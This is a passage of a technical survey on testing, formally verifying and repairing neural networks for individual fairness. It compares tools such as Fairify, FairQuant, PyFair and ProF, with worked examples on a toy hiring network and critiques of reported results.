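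Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) presented *Bita*, a chat assistant that helps testers plan. A tester describes a system or uploads a test plan, and Bita uses a language model and a collection of fairness research to suggest groups or situations that the plan leaves out. For a sign language translator, it flagged the plan's lack of older signers and variation in signing speed. Bita does not generate IDIs or run the model being tested. Johnson and colleagues tried it on two systems, without professional testers.

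The Bita paper also compares Bita with earlier tools on six criteria, and only Bita meets them all. Two of the criteria are a chat interface and answers based on retrieved fairness literature, both features of Bita's own design. The comparison is also inconsistent. According to the text, 39 earlier tools detect bias and 14 evaluate tests, but the accompanying table lists 22 that detect bias and none that evaluate tests. The comparison describes what Bita offers and is not evidence that it finds more discrimination than earlier tools.

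### What a sound comparison reports

1. For each tool, the total number of inputs, the number of distinct inputs, the number of distinct IDIs and the number of starting points they came from.
2. The budget in both model runs and seconds. It should be the same for every tool and include the checks in the global phase.
3. The share of IDIs in a uniform random sample from the same network, with its margin of error.
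4. The number of IDIs that random sampling finds with the same budget.
5. The version of the dataset, the design of the network and its accuracy on unseen records.
6. The spread of results across several networks per dataset, including some that nobody has tuned carefully.
7. Separate results for each dataset and protected attribute, since one extreme ratio can dominate an average.
8. The version of each tool, the hardware, and whether the researchers used the original code or rebuilt it.
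9. The trained networks and all the generated inputs, so that other people can remove duplicates and repeat the count.

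## Proving that a network does not discriminate

A test generator that finds no discriminatory pairs may have missed some that exist. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) repeatedly sampled 100 records from a dataset, changed the protected attribute at random and measured how often the decision changed. The rate was 0% for four Bank Marketing networks with age as the protected attribute, but two search tools found a discriminatory pair in each network.

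A proof covers every record in a stated region of the input space, including records that nobody has tested. The region can be the whole space or a part of it, such as applicants aged 30 to 50. The proof holds only for that region, the protected attributes it considers and that exact network, so retraining the network invalidates it.

### One question about two copies

A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. Fairness verifiers usually work with two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same unprotected values but different protected values, and the verifier checks whether their decisions can differ anywhere in the region. It can find a discriminatory pair (often labelled SAT in published tables), prove that there is none (UNSAT), or run out of time (UNK). SAT therefore means a violation, though it is easy to misread as a pass.

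The question is hard because each neuron with the ReLU activation function is either on, passing its input forward, or off, outputting zero. A network with n such neurons can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> on-off patterns, and the second copy doubles n. Most verifiers were also built to check robustness instead, which requires that small changes to a given input leave the decision the same. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *FairQuant* that extending this requirement to the whole input space would force the network to give everyone the same decision.

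### A complete proof by hand

Kim and colleagues use a tiny hiring network that is small enough to check on paper. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and sex m, with 0 for women and 1 for men. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2s + 0.5m + 1.2e)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.7m + 0.4e)

The network hires an applicant if 0.2h₁ − h₂ is above 0. Among applicants with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, it hires a woman (0.12) but not a man (−0.48), so it discriminates for some inputs. The task is to prove that it never does so for interview scores from 4 to 5.

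No term in h₁ can be negative, so h₁ is always on and adds 0.4s + 0.1m + 0.24e to the output. The other neuron may be on or off, which leaves two cases for each sex.

| | Output if h₂ is off | Output if h₂ is on |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.4s + 0.24e, at least 1.6 | 0.6s − 0.16e, at least 1.6 |
| Man | 0.4s + 0.24e + 0.1, at least 1.7 | 0.6s − 0.16e − 0.6, at least 1.0 |

Each minimum comes from setting s to 4 and e to whichever end of its range gives the lower result. All four minimums are above 0, so the network hires everyone in this region, and changing a person's sex cannot change the decision. The proof also covers fractional values, such as a score of 4.37, which would be missed by testing only whole numbers.

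### Fairify: smaller regions and smaller networks

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, first gave the two-copy question to Z3, a general constraint solver, for 25 networks trained on Census Income, German Credit and Bank Marketing. With 30 hours for each network, Z3 answered for only one. Their tool, Fairify, makes the question easier before calling the solver:

1. **Divide the input space.** Fairify cuts wide features into ranges and treats every combination of ranges as a separate region. This gave 510 regions for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Census Income.
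2. **Remove neurons that are always off.** Fairify calculates the highest input each neuron can receive in the region. If that is 0 or less, removing the neuron changes nothing. In the hiring network, h₂ is off for everyone with a score of at least 4 and no experience, because its input is at most −0.2 × 4 + 0.7 = −0.1.
3. **Call Z3** on two copies of the reduced network, with a limit of 100 seconds per region.

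If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed off in 1,000 simulated runs and have unusually small values. Removing them could change some decisions, so any resulting proof holds only for the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that network instead of the original.

Given 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 of the 25 networks and reached no overall answer for the other six. Given an hour and smaller regions, it found violations in three of those six. The Fairify paper calls a network "verified" once the tool has either proved it fair or found a violation, so the 19 verified networks all discriminate. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) notes that Fairify proved none of the 25 fair.

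It did prove fairness for parts of the input space. For one Bank Marketing network, it proved that 394 of the 510 regions contain no discriminatory pairs, found violations in 114 and left two undecided. But on Census Income, it reached fewer than 1% of the regions for 11 of the 12 networks.

### FairQuant: the share that is certainly fair

Kim and colleagues developed FairQuant to measure how much of the input space is provably fair. It replaces the solver with interval analysis, which calculates a range certain to contain every output for a region of inputs. FairQuant does this once for each protected group. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cutoff, the region is fair. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair in it is discriminatory. Otherwise the region is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two and analyzes each half.

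For the whole hiring network, the ranges are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both include 0, so the first attempt certifies nothing. FairQuant then splits the interview score, because it estimates that the score affects the output more than experience does. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges are above 0, which certifies 12 of the 30 possible pairs, or 40%. A further split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, bringing the total to 60%. Checking all 30 pairs by hand shows that 24 are fair, or 80%. The certified share is always a lower bound on the share of pairs that are fair, and it rises as the program splits further.

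Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on the same 25 networks and seven larger ones trained on COMPAS. FairQuant found discriminatory pairs in all 32, while Fairify found them in 20. For five of the networks, the table shows the share of inputs each tool certified as fair.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify, up to about 30 minutes | FairQuant | Time for FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, BM-5 | 32 | 77.3% | 96.3% | 1 s |
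| German Credit, GC-3 | 9 | 3.0% | 58.4% | 7 s |
| German Credit, GC-5 | 124 | 0% | 99.8% | 1 s |
| Census Income, AC-5 | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 4 min |
| COMPAS, compas-7 | 10,000 | 0% (out of memory) | 97.6% | 101 s |

The result for AC-5 does not mean that the network discriminates in the other 81% of cases. If FairQuant finds a discriminatory pair in a region that it has already split 15 times, it stops splitting and counts the whole region as undecided.

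The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. GC-5 has many more neurons than GC-3 but was far easier to certify, perhaps because it classifies nearly everyone the same way. Its accuracy of 69.3% is about what a network would get by labelling every borrower a good risk.

The experiment with 10,000 neurons shows that interval analysis can handle a large network, but not that it can do so for a large input space. For each COMPAS network, the discriminatory share equals the number of pairs found divided by 625 (for compas-7, 15 / 625 is 2.4%). The input space therefore seems to have had only 625 possible pairs, and if so, 1,250 ordinary runs of the network would have been enough to check them all.

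### PyFair: following the network's own paths

PyFair, the tool by Huang and colleagues, uses concolic testing, which combines concrete runs with symbolic formulas. Symbolic Generation also solves path conditions, but it takes them from a decision tree that approximates the network. PyFair takes them from the network itself:

1. Join two copies of the network so that they share the unprotected inputs and output 1 if their decisions differ.
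2. Run this doubled network on a concrete input and record the condition that switched each neuron on or off.
3. Reverse one condition, keep the earlier ones, and ask a constraint solver for an input that satisfies them all.
4. Run the new input. If the output is 1, report the pair. Otherwise, add the new conditions to the queue and repeat.

In one example, a network takes a protected input x and an unprotected input y, and a second copy of the network receives x′ in place of x. The search starts from x = 0, y = 5 and x′ = 0. The first neuron is on only if x − y > 0, so it is off. Requiring it to be on gives a new input, x = 1, y = 0 and x′ = 2. In the seventh round, the solver returns x = 1, y = 2 and x′ = 0, and the two copies give different outputs.

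If the queue empties without a disagreement, PyFair has examined every path and proved that no discriminatory pair exists. The proof holds only if the formulas represent the network and the valid inputs exactly.

The main experiment, on Fairify's 25 networks, used PyCT, the tool on which PyFair is built, instead of the doubled network. PyCT starts from one real record at a time and changes only the protected value. It found violations in 23 networks and gave no answer for the other two, while Fairify found violations in 19 and gave no answer for the other six. In five networks only PyCT found violations, and in one, GC-4, only Fairify did.

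Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds per network, while PyCT ran up to 30 processes in parallel and took as long as 60,809 seconds. Three of PyCT's 23 successes took more than 1,800 seconds, so it would have had 20 under Fairify's limit, almost the same as Fairify. However, Huang and colleagues warn that the two sets of times are not measured in the same way.

PyFair used the doubled network to test 17 of the 25 models, with two or three attributes protected together. It found violations in 15 models and none in GC-4, and it ran out of time on GC-5.

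**In these tables, "N" means only that the run found no violation, not that the network is proven fair.** For GC-4, PyCT has an N for sex after trying 1,500 records, but Fairify found a violation for the same attribute. Only the last experiment has a column for proofs. For that experiment, Huang and colleagues set every weight leaving the age input to zero in five German Credit networks, so that age could not affect the decision. In 1,800 seconds, PyFair proved the networks with 9 and 10 hidden neurons fair but could not finish the three with 50 to 124, although a person could prove all five fair by looking at the zero weights.

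### How large a network can be

No method has a convincing record of proving ordinary trained networks fair across the whole input space. HyFair, by Akash and colleagues, translates two copies of the network into linear equations with on-off variables and looks for the largest difference between their scores. It found more violations than Fairify on 17 of 20 networks.

| Tool | Largest network tested | Networks proved fair on the whole input space |
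|---|---|---|
| Fairify | 318 neurons | None |
| FairQuant | 10,000 hidden neurons | None |
| PyFair | 200 hidden neurons, before doubling | Two, with age disconnected |
| HyFair | 318 neurons | Two, but Fairify found violations in both |

Work from 2026 may help, although it has mostly concerned properties other than fairness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which tracks the difference between two runs of a network at each neuron. In the hiring network, the input to h₁ ranges from 2 to 16 for women and from 2.5 to 16.5 for men. Those ranges alone would allow a gap of 14.5, but the gap is always 0.5 for two people with the same score and experience. In a test of 817 problems on networks for images and aircraft collision avoidance, SABRE solved more problems than earlier methods. The test covered global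 robustness, which limits how far the output can move when any input changes slightly, so SABRE still needs to be tested on fairness.

General verifiers are now being tried on much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark network with 138 million parameters. For this network, verifiers check the effect of changing the pixels of particular images, which is far easier than comparing every possible pair of applicants. The competition also introduced a new standard format for verification questions. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the format supports several networks and several uses of a network, so testers can write the two-copy question without first building a doubled network.

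Rounding can make a proof and a test disagree. In the hiring network, a man with a score of 1 and no experience gets an output of exactly 0, so the network rejects him but hires the matching woman. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, his output is very slightly above 0, so the network hires him too. Fairify's query would also miss this pair, because it requires one output above 0 and one below. The 2026 competition gave full points for counterexamples that failed the output condition by no more than 0.0001, but Ladner and colleagues did not let them overturn another tool's proof.

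### When to test and when to verify

Counting the possible records first is worthwhile, because if there are few enough, running them all through the network is a complete proof and uses the same arithmetic as the deployed network.

For a larger input space, testing should come first, because one discriminatory pair rules out a proof for the whole space, and most trained networks in these studies had at least one. A full proof is more realistic for a network designed to be fair. Zhang and Sun start training from a provably fair network and restrict every update so that the network stays fair.

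Verification is more useful for narrower claims. For example, Biswas and Rajan describe checking loan decisions only for people in sales who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week. Fairify can also compare people whose unprotected features differ slightly, such as by five years of age, which makes the requirement stricter.

A tester can combine FairQuant with a uniform random sample to find out how common discrimination is. On AC-7, a census network, FairQuant certified 32% of inputs as fair with respect to sex, so up to 68% could be discriminatory. Zhang and colleagues found discrimination in 3.1% of a random sample for a similar network. If the two networks behave alike, most of the inputs FairQuant did not certify are probably fair too. The random sample gives a better estimate of the discriminatory share, while certification gives an upper limit that does not depend on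 which inputs are sampled.

A solver can also supply the first pair when a generator finds no starting point, as in HyFair. Akash and colleagues found that Z3's counterexamples were often close together, while those from their own solver came from different regions, so it may be worth trying both.

Testers should run every counterexample on the original network and check that it is plausible, since one of Fairify's counterexamples described an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. They also need to verify the network again after any repair. Some repairs come with a proof, but the proof in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs.

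## Using the generated cases to repair the network

Papers on test generation often justify finding thousands of IDIs by using them to retrain the network. Udeshi and colleagues report that this reduced discrimination by up to 94%, and Zhang and colleagues report average reductions of 57.2% on tabular data and 60.2% on text. Neither paper reports how retraining affected accuracy or the gaps between groups. In later experiments, researchers found that a repaired network can still fail many tests.

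### Retraining step by step

1. **Select some of the IDIs.** Adding all of them would make the training data resemble the invented records more than real people.
2. **Give both records in a pair the same label,** so that the network learns to treat them alike.
3. **Mix them into the original training data** and train the network again.
4. **Measure the share of IDIs again** and compare it with the share before retraining.

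The second step is hard because an invented person has no true label. Udeshi and colleagues leave labelling outside the scope of their tool, Aequitas, but suggest a majority vote among several classifiers. Classifiers trained on the same data may share the same bias. If they vote separately on the two records in a pair, they may also give them different labels, and training on those labels would teach the network to discriminate. Taking one vote per pair prevents the labels from differing. Zhang and colleagues give no labelling rule for their retraining experiment, which makes it hard to repeat.

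Aequitas chooses the number of added cases by trial and error. It first adds between 1% and 2% of the size of the training data, then 2% to 4%, then 4% to 8%, and trains a new model each time. It stops when the estimated share of IDIs no longer falls. On average it added 7,463 records, or 23% of the training data. Udeshi and colleagues say this procedure guarantees an improvement, but if the first round brings no improvement, Aequitas returns the original model.

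Zhang and colleagues added a random 5% of the IDIs from their generator, ADF, to the training data and averaged the results of five repetitions. If they drew on the IDIs from their main experiment, they added about 2,400 records for sex in Census Income, or 7% of the training data. For age in German Credit, they would have added about 11,700 records, nearly 20 times the 600 real ones, so the network would have learned mostly from generated data.

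### How large the reductions were

The 94% improvement was for a decision tree, whose share of IDIs fell from 0.48% to 0.027%. The neural network in the same experiment improved by only 30%, from 0.39% to 0.28%, and the average improvement over all six models was 43%.

For tables, Zhang and colleagues retrained each network with cases from different generators and measured the share of IDIs among random records:

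| Dataset and protected attribute | Before | After, with cases from Aequitas | After, with cases from ADF | Reduction with ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 10.88% | 4.03% | 2.26% | 79% |
| Census Income, race | 9.75% | 7.05% | 6.15% | 37% |
| Census Income, sex | 3.14% | 2.33% | 1.65% | 47% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.60% | 1.68% | 1.19% | 74% |
| German Credit, age | 27.93% | 13.91% | 12.05% | 57% |
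| German Credit, personal status | 7.68% | 4.58% | 3.93% | 49% |

The average reduction was 57.2% with ADF's cases and 45.1% with those from Aequitas. ADF had found 6 to 42 times as many IDIs, so using 5% of its output added many more cases to the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ADF's cases were better or just more numerous.

### Fresh inputs or old failures

The results for tabular data were measured on new random records that neither generator had produced, so they are good evidence that IDIs became rarer across the input space.

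The 60.2% for text is weaker evidence. Random sampling does not work for text, so Zhang and colleagues ran ADF on held-out comments, collected about 156,000 IDIs per test on average, and counted how many were no longer IDIs for the retrained network. The comments were new, but the generator was the same one that had supplied the training cases, and it had searched for failures of the old network. Retraining moves the decision boundary, which can remove old IDIs and create new ones elsewhere, and the 60.2% reflects only the removals. A useful control would be to retrain on the original comments alone with a different random seed and count how many of the old IDIs disappear.

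Zhang and colleagues also tried certified training, which limits the worst effect that replacing a word can have on the output. It needs no generated IDIs and removed 61.0% of the same test cases.

### When fewer IDIs mean a worse network

A network that gives everyone the same answer has no IDIs, so a reduction in IDIs means little unless accuracy is also reported. One example in *Fairness Invariants* is AC7, a census network that was 85% accurate. After retraining with cases from the generator ExpGA, its IDI count fell 47%, from 23,326 to 12,311, but its accuracy fell to 76%, about what a network would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Its F1 score for high earners was 0.00, so it identified almost none of them. The remaining 12,311 IDIs must lie mostly among records unlike those in the dataset.

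Retraining can also increase the number of IDIs. With cases from Themis, the count rose in at least five of the 12 census networks in the same study. With cases from ExpGA, it rose from 20,481 to 24,652 in the network AC3.

### Testing a repair with other generators

Ma and colleagues repaired networks in several ways, then ran ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and GRFT on the original and repaired versions. The simplest repair, flipping, changes the protected attribute in real records, keeps their true labels and trains the network further. For personal status in German Credit, flipping reduced the share of IDIs among random records from 7.4% to 3.0%. But ADF found 7% more IDIs in the repaired network than in the original, and NeuronFair found nearly six times as many.

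GRFT also repairs the network by training it to give similar outputs for both records in a discriminatory pair. On the same task, this reduced the share of IDIs among random records to 2.0%. NeuronFair then found 95% fewer IDIs than in the original network, but ADF found 20% more, so a tester's verdict on the repair would depend on which of the two methods they used.

These counts show that a thorough search can still find failures even when random records seldom trigger them, but they do not measure how common discrimination is.

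### Group gaps and a simpler repair

None of the retraining results from the Udeshi, Zhang and Ma teams includes a group measure, and there is little reason to expect retraining to narrow group gaps much. A network with no IDIs for sex makes the same decisions as one that never receives the sex field. Deleting the protected columns hardly changed the group gaps in the *Fairway* experiments, so even retraining that removed every IDI could leave those gaps in place.

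A simpler repair is to delete the protected column and retrain, since the new network automatically passes the pair test for that attribute. Ma and colleagues do not include this option in their comparison. A more elaborate repair is worth using only if it has some other advantage, such as higher accuracy or the ability to work without the full training data.

### Provable repair

ProF, the tool by Ma and colleagues, repairs a network and proves part of the result. It takes 100 training records and considers all versions of each one with different protected values:

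1. Calculate a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output in the last hidden layer for all versions of a record.
2. Adjust the earlier layers to narrow those ranges, using a few hundred training records to keep the predictions accurate.
3. Solve for the smallest change to the final layer that puts all versions of each record on the same side of the cutoff.

The third step needs tight ranges. In the paper's toy network, the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, the cutoff is 0, and each neuron ranges from 0 to 14. The lowest possible output is −0.6, because the two neurons cannot both reach 14 for the same person. Treating their ranges as independent would give a minimum of 1 − 2.8 = −1.8. A repair based on that minimum would reduce both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036, when 0.0625 would be enough. ProF changes the network less because it uses formulas that track how the neurons depend on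 the same inputs.

The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. CARE is an older method that looks for the neurons responsible for discrimination and adjusts them.

| Repair | IDIs among real records | IDIs among random records | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 4.8% | – |
| Flipping | 4.1% | 1.9% | −1.8 points |
| CARE | 4.5% | 3.5% | −2.4 points |
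| GRFT | 3.0% | 1.3% | −3.3 points |
| ProF | 0.4% | 0.3% | −2.3 points |

(The paper gives 10.56% for real records before repair, but its nine individual rates average 10.06%.)

ProF removed every violation among the 100 chosen records and their versions, but its proof covers only those, and the rates in the table are measured rather than guaranteed. ProF also did best against the four generators, which found 84% to 95% fewer IDIs on average after the repair. Its weakest result was for race in Census Income, where GRFT still found 74% as many IDIs as before.

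On German Credit, no generator found any IDIs after ProF's repair. The repaired network was 69.7% accurate whether the protected attribute was age or personal status, which is about as accurate as classifying every borrower as a good risk. It may therefore be giving nearly everyone the same answer. The share of borrowers it rejects would show whether it is.

ProF has a clearer advantage under stricter definitions of fairness. Ma and colleagues also required equal decisions for people whose working hours differ by one or whose loan amounts are similar, which deleting a protected column cannot guarantee. On the chosen records, the share with violations rose from 4.7% to 4.8% with flipping, while ProF again reduced it to zero.

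### Fairness invariants

Remi, the tool in *Fairness Invariants*, leaves the network unchanged and looks for readable conditions under which the network discriminates. It labels each pair of records as fair or unfair, depending on whether the network's two decisions agree, and trains a decision tree to predict that label. Each path to a mostly unfair leaf becomes a rule. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system withholds the automatic decision and refers the case to a person.

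On small programs with known faults, the rules can be clear. One program for predicting reoffending treated men and women differently only if they were young and had few past offences. Remi found the rule "age at most 20.5 and at most 3.5 prior offences", which covered all 206 IDIs.

Neural networks need far more rules. For the census network AC1, Remi produced 449 rules with about 19 conditions each, covering 69% of the IDIs that ExpGA had found. The whole set is hard to read, but one rule with four conditions covered half of the IDIs, so the rules that cover the most IDIs are worth inspecting. Using the rules as guardrails reduced the number of IDIs for AC1 from 26,647 to 4,234.

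In a hiring program with 30,000 simulated applicants, the guardrails cut the number of IDIs from 2,250 to 2, but they also stopped 2,670 decisions that were not discriminatory, which the IDI count does not include. About 16% of applicants would need human review, and the reviewers may discriminate too. The 2,250 cases also appear to be the ones Remi learned its rules from, so the guardrails might do worse on new applicants.

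### Counterfactual datasets

Retraining with IDIs does not correct biased labels in the original data. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, look for a few training labels on which one person's decision depends. Their method can start with someone who passes the pair test, such as a woman who gets a low-income prediction that stays the same when her sex is changed:

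1. Rank the training records by how strongly their labels affect her prediction and how similar they are to her.
2. Flip the label of the first record, retrain the network and check her prediction.
3. If it has not changed, flip the second label as well, and continue up to a set limit.

If her prediction changes, the altered training data is a counterfactual dataset. The ranking is necessary because there are about 2.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways to choose 10 labels from 10,000 records.

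To estimate a label's effect, the method replaces the network with a linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. If a person's score is 0.35 and one record with label 0 has a weight of 0.2, changing that label to 1 raises the score to 0.55, past a cutoff of 0.5. The method measures how similar two records are by comparing which hidden neurons are on or off for each. If the records differ in 8 of 100 neurons, their similarity is 0.92.

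Kim and colleagues tested their method on more than 1,100 people from seven datasets. On the larger datasets, it found counterfactual datasets for more people than the alternatives did, including some whose scores were far from the cutoff.

A counterfactual dataset shows that a decision depends on certain labels, but someone still has to check whether those labels are biased. Retraining a network can also change a prediction by chance, so a tester should first retrain it several times without flipping any labels. As an audit, the method is most practical for giving people a short list of training records to check.

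### A procedure for repair

1. Before generating any cases, set aside real records for the final test. Measure the original network's accuracy, group gaps and share of IDIs on them, and its share of IDIs among random records.
2. Generate IDIs from the training records only. Remove duplicates, give each pair one label and record the labelling rule.
3. Retrain with several amounts of added data, and choose between them on a separate validation set. For comparison, also retrain without the added cases, with flipped real records, and without the protected column.
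4. Repeat each version with several random seeds.
5. Test the chosen network on fresh random records and with a second generator that supplied no training cases. Give that generator the same budget before and after the repair. For a small network, PyFair is a good choice because it follows the network's own paths instead of gradients.
6. Report the accuracy, the share of each decision and the group gaps beside the share of IDIs. For guardrails, add the share of decisions they withhold.
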